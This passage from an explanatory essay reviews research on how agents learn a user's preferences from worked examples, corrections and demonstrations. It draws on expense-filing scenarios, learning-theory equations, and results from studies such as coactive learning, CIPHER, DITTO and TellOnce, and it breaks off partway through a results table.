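Wang and colleagues tested whether better examples would solve this. For each problem, they retrieved similar problems with long, high-quality solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and put them in the prompts of five smaller reasoning models. On the 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 per cent, and three lowered it by up to 35 per cent. On a set of hard science questions, three examples lowered it by 4 to 8 per cent. Accuracy fell for every model, including the largest, which had 32 billion parameters, and it fell further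 with more examples.

They blame two failures. In one, the model treats a similar problem as the same problem and copies steps from its solution. In the other, it overlooks the method it should have reused. One problem was about people sitting in a row of 16 chairs, where nobody may have neighbours on both sides. The example showed how to turn a rule into a list of forbidden patterns. The model should have listed groups of three adjacent chairs, but it assumed that no two people could sit together.

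Their example of copying is less convincing. The problem was to arrange the digits 1 to 8 into a number divisible by 22, and the researchers criticize the model for concluding that the digits in odd and even positions both add up to 18. That conclusion is correct. The digits total 36, so for the number to be divisible by 11, the two sums must differ by 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would make one sum 7, but four different digits from this set add up to at least 10. The overall drop in accuracy doesn't depend on this case, but the mistake is a reason to be cautious about the researchers' explanation.

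*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reported a milder result. Worked examples no longer improved the mathematical reasoning of strong models, which tended to ignore the examples' content, and mainly helped to set the format of the answer. Wang and colleagues' results may differ partly because their examples were much longer and deliberately similar to the problem. The developers of AliceAI-Foundation found that longer worked examples generally improved base models' scores on a standard mathematics test, but they used no examples for harder problems because examples can constrain how long a model reasons.

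Wang and colleagues recovered some of the value of examples with a method called Insight-to-Solve. The model compares the old problem with the new one, extracts the techniques that carry over, and then solves the new problem without seeing the old solution. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, improved from 34 to 48 per cent on the AIME. The reasoning model o1-mini gained only 2.7 points, less than one of the competition's 30 problems. Work2Skill handles recordings similarly, giving the agent that carries out the task written instructions instead of the recording.

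Wang and colleagues report that OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models recommends against chain-of-thought prompts, which tell or show a model how to reason step by step. This advice is about how the model should reason, whereas the employee's summaries show the output she wants. A strong model can often work out how to solve a mathematics problem, but it cannot infer that her manager expects a heading called "Ask". The losses on mathematics and medical questions are therefore weak evidence against giving a reasoning model samples of a finished document.

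## Corrections and edits as instructions

Samples show the agent what the employee wants before it starts. Once it is filing receipts and drafting summaries, she can also teach it by correcting its mistakes. Suppose its rule files 95 of 100 receipts correctly. If she demonstrated how to file receipts picked at random, she would need 20 on average to reach one that the rule gets wrong, whereas a correction starts with one. Unless she has made a mistake or an exception, the correction rules out the agent's current rule. It can also expose an error that the system's own questions would miss. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that models consistently did better with users' feedback than without it.

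A correction doesn't show which rule should replace the wrong one. In May, the agent files a 52-euro taxi receipt from 10:40 in the evening under "Travel", and the employee changes the category to "Client entertainment". In March, she had filed a taxi receipt under "Travel" herself, for a morning ride she took alone. At least six rules could explain the change.

| Rule that fits the change | Airport taxi, 8 am, 55 euros, alone | Taxi home, 11 pm, 30 euros, alone | Dinner with a client |
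| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only this receipt is different | Travel | Travel | Meals |
| Taxis after 8 pm are client entertainment | Travel | Client entertainment | Meals |
| Taxis above 50 euros are | Client entertainment | Travel | Meals |
| Taxi rides with a client are | Travel | Travel | Meals |
| Everything with a client is | Travel | Travel | Client entertainment |
| All taxis are, from now on | Client entertainment | Client entertainment | Meals |

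She made the change because she was taking a client back to his hotel. The receipt shows the time and the amount but not the passengers, so an agent that looks only at receipts would choose among the wrong rules.

### Learning from answers that are only somewhat better

Corrections are often incomplete. An employee may fix the headings in a draft summary but leave a clumsy sentence because she is short of time. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, showed that a system can learn from such corrections even if the user never supplies the best answer.

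In round t, the system receives a context xₜ, such as her notes for the week, and presents an answer yₜ. She returns an improved answer ȳₜ. U(x, y) is the value of an answer to her, which the system never observes, and y*ₜ is the best possible answer. Regret is the average value lost over T rounds:

REG_T = (1/T) · sum over t of [U(xₜ, y*ₜ) − U(xₜ, yₜ)]

The theory requires her corrections to recover at least a fraction α of what the draft lacked:

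U(xₜ, ȳₜ) − U(xₜ, yₜ) ≥ α · [U(xₜ, y*ₜ) − U(xₜ, yₜ)] − ξₜ

If a draft is worth 40, the best summary is worth 100, and α is 0.25, her version must be worth at least 55. The term ξₜ covers rounds in which she falls short of this or makes the draft worse.

The learning algorithm describes each answer by a list of numerical features φ(x, y), such as its length, and gives each feature a weight. It presents the answer with the highest weighted sum and updates the weights w after each correction:

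wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + φ(xₜ, ȳₜ) − φ(xₜ, yₜ)

If she deletes a greeting, for example, the weight on greetings falls. Shivaswamy and Joachims proved that

REG_T ≤ (1/αT) · (sum of ξₜ) + 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T)

where w* is the vector of her true weights and R is the greatest length a feature vector can have. If all her corrections are good enough, the first term is zero, and the second halves whenever the number of rounds quadruples. The proof compares two quantities. Every improvement she makes moves w further in the direction of w*, but the length of w can grow only in proportion to √T, because the system always presents the answer that its current weights rate highest. Her total improvement therefore can't keep growing in proportion to T, as it would if the drafts stayed equally bad. No algorithm can guarantee a faster rate in general.

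The guarantee assumes that her preferences stay fixed and are a weighted sum of features the system already has. It does not hold for the evening taxi if no feature records who was in the car. *Coactive Critiquing* (2016) addresses this by letting the user also explain what is wrong with an answer, which can give the system a new feature. The bound is loose for small numbers of corrections. With R and ‖w*‖ equal to 1, α at 0.25 and ξₜ at zero, the bound after a year of weekly summaries is about 1.1, while the most any answer can lose is 2.

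Shivaswamy and Joachims checked the assumption about improvements with data from 16 students searching the web. They moved the results a student had clicked to the top of the list. According to human relevance ratings, the new order was better than the original for about 60 per cent of queries and worse for about 10 per cent. *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli, 2014) extended the theory to experts who can make only small local improvements, and measured how much effort learning required from them.

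### CIPHER: turning an edit into a written preference

Later researchers used language models to put the reason for an edit into words, so that nobody has to choose the features in advance. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, call their framework PRELUDE and the algorithm that implements it CIPHER. If the agent drafts y and the user changes it to y′, the cost of that round is

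c = Δ(y, y′)

where Δ is the edit distance, the smallest number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. The aim is to keep the total over all rounds low. This cost measures typing and not importance, so deleting a friendly paragraph costs more than correcting a wrong date.

Suppose the employee turns a drafted summary into a list and deletes its greeting. CIPHER prompts a language model to infer a preference that would explain the edit, such as "short bulleted list, no greeting", and stores this description with a vector that represents her notes. When new notes arrive, CIPHER finds the stored contexts with the most similar vectors, uses the model to merge their preferences into one, and adds the result to the prompt for the next draft. The model's weights never change, and she can read and edit the descriptions.

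Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER with GPT-4 on summarizing 200 documents and writing 200 emails from notes. A second GPT-4 simulated the user, with hidden preferences that depended on where each document came from, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and a question-and-answer style for film reviews. The table gives the total edit distance in tokens.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
| --- | --- | --- |
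| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for all documents, updated continually | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five similar past edits in the prompt | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER, merging five stored preferences | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| The true preference in the prompt | 6,573 | 1,851 |

With a different vector representation, CIPHER's total editing for emails fell to 8,391, 73 per cent less than with no learning. Its summaries still needed five times as much editing as those of an agent that knew the true preferences. Applying a learned preference in the wrong context can be worse than learning nothing, since using a single preference for all documents increased the editing of summaries by 20 per cent.

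The evidence from people is limited. Seven people compared 15 pairs of summaries, and in 11 pairs a majority preferred CIPHER's summary to the one written from past edits. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) also criticize the benchmark in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, because some of its hidden preferences, such as "clear", describe what a model does anyway, and because edit distance varies a lot between drafts written to the same preferences.

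### DITTO: ranking the user's text above the model's drafts

Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, change the model's weights instead. Their method, DITTO, needs fewer than ten texts that the user has written or edited. It first trains the model briefly on these texts, then has it write its own drafts for the same prompts. DITTO assumes that the user's text is better than any of the drafts, so seven texts with ten drafts each give 70 comparisons without further work from her. It then trains the model to make the preferred text in each pair more probable relative to the other, writes new drafts with the updated model, and repeats. The full ranking is

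user's texts ≥ newest drafts ≥ older drafts ≥ first drafts

Most of DITTO's comparisons are between the user's text and a current draft, and the rest involve older drafts. Generating all drafts at the start, rather than producing fresh ones along the way, lowered DITTO's win rate against other methods from 70.1 to 57.3 per cent.

In a study with 16 people, each participant supplied four emails and then chose between emails that different methods had produced for new tasks. DITTO, running on the small open model Mistral 7B, won 68.8 per cent of its comparisons. Ordinary training on the same emails won 55.5 per cent. GPT-4 won 51.6 per cent with the emails in its prompt and 46.9 per cent with a prompt the participant had written. A 2026 model might imitate samples in its prompt much better than GPT-4 did. DITTO also assumes that the user's own writing is better than the model's drafts, which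 can be false in ordinary work. If the employee forgets to mention a late delivery in her summary, DITTO still ranks that summary above a draft that includes the delay. Unlike with CIPHER, she also can't inspect what the model learned.

### Three ways to use the same edit

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to train a model on a user's edits. The first treats the edited version as the target, so if the employee fixes three of five faults in a draft, the model learns to reproduce the other two. The second treats the edited version only as better than the draft, which avoids this problem but gives the model less specific guidance about what to write. The third predicts how much editing a draft will need and trains the model to reduce that amount. Misra and colleagues proved that the best choice depends on the user, the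 data and the model. They therefore train several models and, as a new user edits the models' drafts, increasingly use the one that needs the least editing. This combination did better than any single method on tasks adapted from PRELUDE.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues improved the written preferences instead. Their method, PROSE, drafts a text from its current description of the user's preferences and compares the draft with the user's own text. It revises the description until the two texts match or it reaches a limit. It then splits the description into parts, such as "use emojis", and drops any part that earlier samples don't support. In their tests with four models, PROSE beat CIPHER by 33 per cent.

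### Saving corrections in memory and skills

An agent that has stored a correction doesn't necessarily follow it. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected 142 corrections that one programmer gave to coding agents over about two months. They built 19 new tasks in which 29 of the programmer's preferences applied, and tested six models.

| What the agent had | Preferences followed |
| --- | --- |
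| The task only | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0, a general memory system | 42.5% |
| All the rules, in plain language | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules | 54.0% |
| Relevant rules with conditions and a check on the result | 70.1% |

Agents sometimes repeated a rule in their plans and then broke it. TellOnce therefore turns a correction into a rule with a scope, conditions and exceptions. Where possible, it also prepares a test of whether the agent followed the rule, and tries the test on invented cases before using it. During later tasks, the test can block an action or send a reply back for revision. In the employee's case, the test could compare the category with the rule about clients before the agent clicks "Submit", if the agent knows who was in the taxi.

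Zhou and colleagues then had simulated users correct agents during one set of tasks and gave the agents new tasks without corrections. On ClawArena, a benchmark of long work scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol broke a preference on 81.5 per cent of questions with the best competing memory system and on 39.2 per cent with TellOnce. When it received the relevant rules as text, without checks, the figure was 55.5 per cent. Much of the gain therefore came from writing better rules. Task scores barely changed. GPT-6 Luna both ran TellOnce's semantic checks and judged the final results, which may have favoured TellOnce.

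Other systems rewrite the skill itself. This is riskier than adding a note, because the new text can replace instructions that worked. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) describes SkillOpt, which makes small edits and keeps them only if they raise the average score on a set of test cases. *MaskClaw* (2026) learns from users' edits, cancellations and rejections, and also accepts a change only if the score improves. *SkillEvo* (2026) sorts failures by cause and revises the skill only for those caused by missing knowledge. In the released version of *EvoAgent* (2026), the user confirms every change. That suits the employee best, because her only test set is her old receipts.

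### One-off fixes that become rules

The employee may have changed the evening taxi's category because a manager asked her to for that one ride. An agent that stores "taxis are client entertainment" will then misfile every later ride. *MindMemOS* (2026) keeps corrections that concern only the current task out of lasting memory. It also uses these corrections to find and remove one-off instructions that it stored by mistake.

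Zhou and colleagues tested TellOnce's version of this decision on 192 instructions. It accepted 113 of the 120 that should last, rejected all 48 that applied only to the current task, and set aside all 24 that were unclear about when they applied. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, set aside only 18 of those 24. These results apply to instructions given in words, which can include phrases such as "for this refactor only", unlike a changed menu choice.

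PROSE can work without such a phrase because it compares a new preference with earlier samples. This kind of check could reject the rule "taxis are client entertainment" because the March receipt would contradict it. But it could also reject a real change of policy for the same reason. With only one correction, the agent would do better to ask whether the change applies to all rides with clients.

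### Silence that counts as approval

If the user leaves a draft nearly unchanged, CIPHER stores the preference it used for that draft as the preference for that context, even if she sent the draft without reading it. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues add that an unedited draft might meet 65 per cent of her preferences or all of them. In their own benchmark, the simulated user writes every text independently, which removes the ambiguity but would defeat the purpose of having an assistant. The coactive algorithm is more cautious and doesn't change its weights when the user leaves an answer unchanged. TellOnce likewise learns nothing from the feedback "Looks good".

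*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) shows how much harm misreading a user's reaction can do. Small language models did simulated shopping tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts that a separate model judged successful from the user's reaction. One version of this judge counted polite thanks as approval, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night's training. The next version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, and ignored the reaction if not. For two weeks, four of its five runs performed about as well as runs trained on the true outcomes. They then got worse, and by day 60 they did no better than models that judged themselves, although their training examples were still mostly correct. Kongsilp attributes the decline to having too few examples.

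That remedy fails when the user can't see the result. In a customer-service test, the judge read the simulated customers' reactions correctly, but in 80 per cent of the attempts it accepted, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it anyway. The employee has a similar problem if the accounts department rejects an entry weeks after she saw the confirmation page. Praise in real chats is also an imperfect guide. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that the prompts that led to positive feedback were slightly lower in quality and more toxic than randomly chosen ones. The user's next action may be better evidence. A labelling guide in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) counts building on an answer as acceptance and treats a newly stated preference as neutral, because the agent could not have known it.

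### Corrections that conflict

In June, the employee changes another evening taxi from "Client entertainment" back to "Travel". How the agent should respond depends on why the two corrections differ. *VehicleMemBench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants in shared cars, distinguishes several cases that also occur in an office.

| Why the corrections differ | What the agent should do |
| --- | --- |
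| A colleague made one of them | Keep a separate rule for each person |
| A client was in only one of the taxis | Keep both, each with its condition |
| The company changed its policy | Follow the newer rule and keep the older one as history |
| The first correction was a mistake | Delete the first rule |

A system that always follows the latest correction handles the last two cases but gets the first two wrong. TellOnce compares each correction with its existing rules and can revise a rule, replace it or add an exception. On 16 real corrections, it chose the right kind of update 15 times, and in 13 cases it also identified the right rule to change. Most of its errors involved several similar rules. The sample is small, and Zhou and colleagues did not test it with users who keep changing their minds over a long period.

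The agent also has to remove old rules from its memory. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) follows one simulated user whose tastes in food change. An agent that kept a single summary and crossed out old preferences did better than one that searched a store of past records and often failed to retrieve what it needed. Telling the agent that an earlier statement was wrong may not be enough. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tested agents that had saved users' false claims, and found that asking them to edit their notes reduced later errors more than retracting the claim in conversation. With one agent, two rounds of editing lowered the failure rate from 35.3 to 29.9 per cent, although about three quarters of the saved claims were still in its notes.

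Even without conflicts, a large collection of rules is harder to use. When Zhou and colleagues increased TellOnce's library from 47 to 497 rules, the share of relevant rules it selected for a task fell from 93.3 to 80 per cent.

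## Choosing examples that teach

When the employee records a demonstration, she can choose which receipt to file and change how she files it, whereas a correction concerns whichever receipt the agent got wrong. Many people probably do neither, and just record themselves filing whatever receipt they have as usual. Someone who wants to show a task, rather than just do it, may act differently so that whoever is watching learns the rule behind her actions.

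In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) measured this difference in two experiments with 60 people each. In the first, participants moved across a small grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. Others earned a bonus based on how well a partner who didn't know the right goal did after seeing their moves. One goal was up and to the right of the start, and another was in the lower right corner. Going up first and going right first were equally quick ways to reach the former, but going up first was more revealing because going right first looked like heading for the lower corner. In every three trials with a given goal, people who were showing took the more revealing route 1.82 times on average, compared with 1.05 for people who were doing. The people who were showing did this even though reaching the goal was enough to identify it.

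In the second experiment, each of three tile colours could be safe or carry a two-point penalty, and white tiles were always safe. People doing the task took efficient routes. People showing it walked over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for people doing the task. Both groups won about the same number of points. Ho and colleagues then gave the paths to a standard algorithm that infers what a person values from their behaviour. It estimated the tiles' values more accurately from the showing paths, although it assumes that people are simply doing the task, so a demonstrator can help even a system that has no model of teaching.

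The extra moves did no harm in that grid, but GPA would repeat them every time it replayed the workflow. An employee recording office work would do better to choose a more revealing receipt than to add steps.

### How few examples could be enough

Goldman and Kearns, in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, proposed a measure of how many examples a perfect teacher needs. The teaching dimension of a rule h is the size of the smallest set of examples D that eliminates every other rule in the version space:

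TD(h, H) = min |D| such that VS(H, D) = {h}

The teaching dimension of the whole set H is the number needed for its hardest rule.

Four of the five surname rules can each be taught with one example from the names Ada Lovelace, Mary Ann Evans, Christopher Lee and Grace Hopper. Only "second word" gives "Ann" for Mary Ann Evans, for example, and only "longest word" gives "Christopher" for Christopher Lee. "Last word" needs both of those names, so the teaching dimension of the set of rules is 2. The teaching dimension also depends on which inputs the teacher can use. Christopher Lee's full name was Christopher Frank Carandini Lee, and each of the five rules gives a different answer for it. A user who added the full name to her spreadsheet could teach any of the rules with one example.

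A good teacher saves the most examples when a rule has a threshold, such as the 200-euro spending limit. In *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012), a learner that receives n random examples still has an error of about 1/n, and one that chooses its own questions has an error of about 1/2ⁿ after n questions. A teacher needs only two examples, so the employee could show a 200-euro expense that she submits directly and a 201-euro one that she sends to her manager. If an agent knew only that the limit was a whole number of euros up to 1,000, it would need about ten yes-or-no questions to find it.

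For rules that require several conditions at once, *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* gives the teaching dimension as

min(r + 2, n + 1)

where n is the number of yes-or-no features and r is the number that matter. Suppose a taxi ride counts as client entertainment only if a client was in the car and the ride was after 8 pm, and each receipt has ten features. The employee needs four examples. Two are rides that qualify but differ in all eight of the other features, which shows that none of the eight matters. The third is an evening ride without a client, and the fourth is a daytime ride with one. Adding more irrelevant features would not increase the number.

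These figures assume the teacher knows which rules the learner is considering, but the employee teaching an agent doesn't know this. Some rules are also hard for anyone to teach. *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* (Servedio, 2001) proves that the teaching dimension can be exponential for rules that combine many conditions with "and" and "or".

### Reasoning back from the teacher's choice

So far, the learner has only discarded rules that contradict an example. If it knows that someone chose the example to teach it, the choice itself is also evidence. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, express this idea in two equations. The teacher picks example d for rule h with a probability that depends on how strongly d would lead the learner to h:

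P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

The learner then works backwards from that choice:

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) · P(h)

Here P(h) is the probability of the rule before any examples. If α is zero, the teacher picks any correct example at random, and if α is very large, she picks only the best ones. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1. Each equation depends on the other, so they solve them in rounds. They start with a learner who expects random examples, work out how a teacher would choose examples for that learner, and then work out how a learner would interpret that teacher's choices. They repeat these steps until the probabilities stop changing.

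There are few enough surname rules to do this by hand. We assume that all five are equally probable and that the teacher can use only the four names. The table shows the probability that a literal learner, who only checks which rules fit the one example given, assigns to the right rule.

| Rule being taught | Ada Lovelace | Mary Ann Evans | Christopher Lee | Grace Hopper | Row total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
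| Last word | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1.28 |
| Second word | 1/5 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1.78 |
| Everything after the first space | 1/5 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1.78 |
| Everything from the fifth character | 1/5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.20 |
| Longest word | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1.95 |

The teacher's probability of choosing a name is that name's entry divided by the row total. A teacher of "last word" picks Mary Ann Evans with probability 0.5/1.28 = 0.39. A teacher of "longest word" picks her with probability 0.5/1.95 = 0.26 and Christopher Lee about half the time.

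Now the learner sees that "Mary Ann Evans" gives "Evans". A literal learner splits evenly between "last word" and "longest word". A learner who considers how the teacher chose gets

P(last word) = 0.39 / (0.39 + 0.26) = 0.60

"Longest word" becomes less likely because someone teaching it would have been more likely to use Christopher Lee as the example. A second round of the same reasoning raises the probability of "last word" to 0.63.

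The learner also draws a conclusion from Ada Lovelace, which fits all five rules, and raises the probability of "last word" from 0.20 to 0.29. After any single example, the rules that still fit have equal entries in that example's column, so only their row totals affect their order. The learner prefers the rule with the lowest total. That rule is the hardest to teach, and a teacher of an easier rule would probably have found a better example.

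### Do people teach and learn this way?

Shafto and colleagues tested the model with a game in which a teacher marks points inside or outside a rectangle that the learner can't see. A literal learner would need two points just inside opposite corners and four just outside the edges to identify the rectangle with certainty. Eighteen students acted as teachers with two points each. After adjustment for area, 87 per cent of the points they placed inside were in the corners, and 97 per cent of those outside were close to the edge.

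Other students had to guess the rectangle. When they believed a teacher had chosen two points inside it, they tended to draw a rectangle with the points near its corners, but students who had picked the points themselves didn't. A learner who trusts the teacher can therefore make a good guess from two points instead of six. The model fitted less well when one point was inside the rectangle and one outside, except among students who had first played the teacher.

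### Programs that expect informative examples

Researchers call a system pragmatic if it interprets examples in this way, after the branch of linguistics that studies how listeners work out what speakers mean. Pu, Ellis and colleagues (2020), in *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication*, built such a system for drawing patterns of chickens, pigs and pebbles on a 7 × 7 grid. It chooses among 17,976 programs. The user places one symbol at a time, and the system responds with its best guess at the whole pattern. To interpret several symbols, it multiplies the probabilities of the teacher's successive choices:

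P_teacher(d₁, d₂, … | h) = P(d₁ | h) · P(d₂ | h, d₁) · …

Forty-eight people each described ten patterns to a literal robot and a pragmatic one. They needed an average of 2.8 fewer symbols with the pragmatic robot (95 per cent confidence interval 2.35 to 3.22), and 77 per cent found it easier. People used extra pebbles to show the literal robot where a pattern ended, but they could place symbols at opposite corners and let the pragmatic robot infer the size.

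Pu and colleagues also compared the participants with a simulated ideal teacher. The participants did about as well as the ideal teacher with the pragmatic robot but significantly worse with the literal one. This suggests that people expect a listener to notice why they chose an example, and struggle when it doesn't.

The exact calculation compares programs and examples many times, which is too slow for a large set of programs, so later systems approximate it.

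- *Efficient Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Informative Specifications* (Vaduguru, Ellis and Pu, 2022) reasons about each part of a program separately. On people's own examples, this did better than the exact calculation, perhaps because people also think about the parts separately.
- *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers* (Vaduguru, Fried and Pu, 2023) has one model choose informative examples for another and trains both on the results. The task was to infer regular expressions, which are patterns that match pieces of text. In a study with 11 people, accuracy was 22.8 percentage points higher than with a literal model. The system also matched one trained on examples that people had written.
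- *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings* (Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues, 2024) replaces the calculation with a single ranking of all programs. With eight participants, it found the right regular expression in 93.75 per cent of cases, compared with 65.63 per cent for a literal system. The paper proves that such a ranking loses nothing when there is only one example, for the reason that the row totals in the surname table illustrate. With several examples, it is an approximation.

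The consistent gains are encouraging, but Pu is an author of all four papers and the later user studies were small. The participants were also trying to communicate a pattern the researchers had given them, so they had good reason to choose their examples carefully.

### When nobody chose the example carefully

An employee who records whichever receipt is on her desk can mislead a system that assumes she chose it. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that her company has a 200-euro limit, and she could have recorded either a 38-euro receipt or a 410-euro one. She records the 38-euro receipt. A literal learner stays at 10 per cent, because the recording fits both possibilities. Under the teaching model, someone with a limit to teach would have picked the small receipt with probability 0.1/1.1 = 0.09, and someone without one with probability 0.9/1.9 = 0.47. The agent's estimate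 falls to

(0.1 × 0.09) / (0.1 × 0.09 + 0.9 × 0.47) = 0.02

The agent becomes more confident that there is no limit, although the company has one and the employee simply didn't think of it.

People make similar mistakes. In another experiment, Shafto and colleagues showed 84 people three lines from an invented category and asked which other lines belonged to it. They varied how they chose the three lines and what they told people about the choice. People accepted the narrowest range of lines when they believed a teacher had picked examples that were actually random. Teachers often include a short line and a long one to mark the category's limits. Random sets usually cover a smaller range, so people who thought a teacher had picked them placed the limits too close together.

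Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether a robot does worse by wrongly assuming that a person is teaching it or by wrongly assuming that they aren't. In their example, a robot watches a person to learn whether it may walk on grass. Pavement is always allowed. If grass is allowed too, a person who is just going somewhere is equally likely to choose either, while a person who is teaching always walks on the grass. Suppose the robot starts out thinking grass is as likely to be allowed as forbidden, then sees someone on the pavement. If it assumes the person is just going somewhere, it concludes there is a 2/3 probability that grass is forbidden, but if it assumes it is being taught, it is certain that grass is forbidden.

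Milli and Dragan proved that the literal assumption is safer whenever the person and the robot share the same goal. Write U for how well they do together, with the person first and the robot second:

U(teaching, trusting) ≥ U(teaching, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, trusting)

A trusting robot assumes that the person is teaching. The outcome is best when the person teaches and the robot is trusting, and worst when a trusting robot is paired with a person who isn't teaching. The first and last inequalities hold because each robot responds optimally to the kind of person it expects. The middle one holds because a person who teaches does at least as well with a literal robot as a person who doesn't.

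They then tested both robots on the paths from Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile experiment. As the proof predicts, the trusting robot did significantly worse with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. The trusting robot was also slightly less accurate than the literal one when people were trying to teach. That difference was not significant, so it isn't good evidence that trust did harm, but trust clearly brought no large benefit.

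One reason is that people differ in how they teach. The teaching model fit only 70 per cent of the people in the showing group better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the trusting robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The trusting robot still did better in that simulation, so real people must also have departed from the model in other ways. Giving the robot a model that predicted people's paths better didn't make its inferences more accurate.

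These results seem to conflict with those of Pu and colleagues, but Pu's participants saw a guess after every symbol and could correct a wrong one with the next, while the people in the coloured-tile task got no feedback. An employee whose recording an agent will use next month is closer to the second group, unless the agent gives her a draft to check.

### What to record

Milli and Dragan suggest making it easier for people to teach instead of designing robots on the assumption that people teach well. Several rules for recording a task follow from this research. The experiments don't show how much these rules would improve a recording of office software, because the tasks used grids, lines and text patterns, and participants received a goal rather than advice.

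The first is to record a case where plausible rules give different results. If an agent might file everything under "Travel", a lunch receipt is a better demonstration than a taxi receipt. This advice has the most support, since people in several experiments chose revealing examples without being told to, and learners did better with them.

If one recording isn't enough, the second should depend on what she wants to teach. To show that details don't matter, she should change as many as possible at once, including the merchant, date, amount and file name. To show that a condition matters, she should change only that condition. If she recorded a 38-euro taxi and then a 210-euro lunch that needed approval, the agent couldn't tell whether the amount or the meal was the reason. This advice follows from the mathematics of teaching rules with several conditions. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) also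 offers some related evidence. It found that people who teach regular expressions give examples in related clusters, which can greatly help a learner that takes the clusters into account.

To teach a limit, she should show one case just on each side of it, as the students did with the edges of the rectangle. This works for an amount in euros because 200 and 201 are easy to tell apart. Close pairs may not help when the cases are easily confused. Shafto and colleagues cite an experiment with hard-to-distinguish shapes where people chose examples away from the boundary, and their model predicted the same preference once they allowed for errors of perception. To teach an agent which emails are urgent, a clearly urgent one and a clearly routine one would therefore be a better start than two borderline cases.

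Finally, she can tell the agent how she chose the case. If she says "This was the first receipt in the pile," the agent knows not to read anything into the small amount. If she says "I picked this one because it needs approval," it knows what to look for. The experiment with lines supports this for people, who drew different conclusions from the same examples depending on how they thought someone had chosen them.

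## When a demonstration says more than a description

The employee teaches partly in words when she explains why she picked a receipt, and words are enough for some parts of the task. She can say "Anything above 200 euros needs my manager's approval" instead of showing the pair of receipts on either side of the limit. Other parts are easier to show. She can open the folder where she keeps her scans faster than she can explain where it is, and she may not remember its name until she sees it.

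### Teaching the same rule by message or by example

*Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) compared demonstrations with descriptions in an online game for pairs of players. The learner moved a figure around a screen with 20 objects, each worth plus or minus one point, and had eight seconds to collect the good ones. The objects were blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow, which made eight kinds, and a hidden rule determined which kinds were good. Only the teacher could see the objects' values. After each of ten rounds, some teachers typed messages to the learner, and others played the same round while the learner watched.

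In the simplest rules, a single feature determined an object's value. For example, all pink objects might be good. Intermediate rules combined two features, as in "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes", and the hardest rules depended on all three.

At the end, the researchers asked each learner for the value of all eight kinds. Of the 227 pairs, 208 had completed every round. Learners who had received messages answered more accurately than those who had received demonstrations, and the gap was larger for more complex rules. The published regression implies that their odds of a right answer were about 1.2 times as high for the simplest rules, 2.3 times for intermediate rules and 3.6 times for the hardest.

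A message can state the rule, whereas a demonstration only gives examples of it. Each of the eight kinds can be good or bad, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The seven words about pink and blue shapes give the values of all eight kinds. An example gives the value of only one, so a learner who knows the values of four kinds still has 2⁴ = 16 possible rules to choose from. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to choose a rule that was too simple. If a teacher collected mostly triangles, for example, a learner might conclude that all triangles were good and nothing else was. The statistical evidence for this tendency was weak (p = 0.045).

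Better demonstrations might have narrowed the difference. In a second experiment with the same game, 1,078 of 1,430 demonstrations earned the highest possible score for the round, so most teachers just played well, whereas the people in Ho and colleagues' tile experiment had deliberately made their paths informative. Demonstrations also left learners to figure out most of the rules themselves. With intermediate rules, people who taught by demonstration found the game easy while their learners found it hard, but teachers and learners who used messages agreed about the difficulty. A recording that was easy for an employee to make may likewise leave the agent a lot to work out.

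### When the teacher sees something different

The second experiment, which 284 pairs completed, tested why messages had worked so well. Some teachers could not see the colours, shapes and fills. They knew which objects were good but had no features to name, so they wrote messages such as "top left the top 2 are negative". Their learners did much worse, while demonstrations worked about as well as before. Even with the simplest rules, pairs who used messages in this condition scored fewer points over the game than pairs who used demonstrations. One teacher typed out the value of every object in every round, but most found this too laborious.

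An earlier version of the game gives a clearer idea of the size of the effect. In Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, objects were worth between −10 and 10 points, and 164 pairs earned these average scores:

| How the teacher taught | Teacher saw colours and shapes | Teacher saw only the values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages | 100 | 59 |
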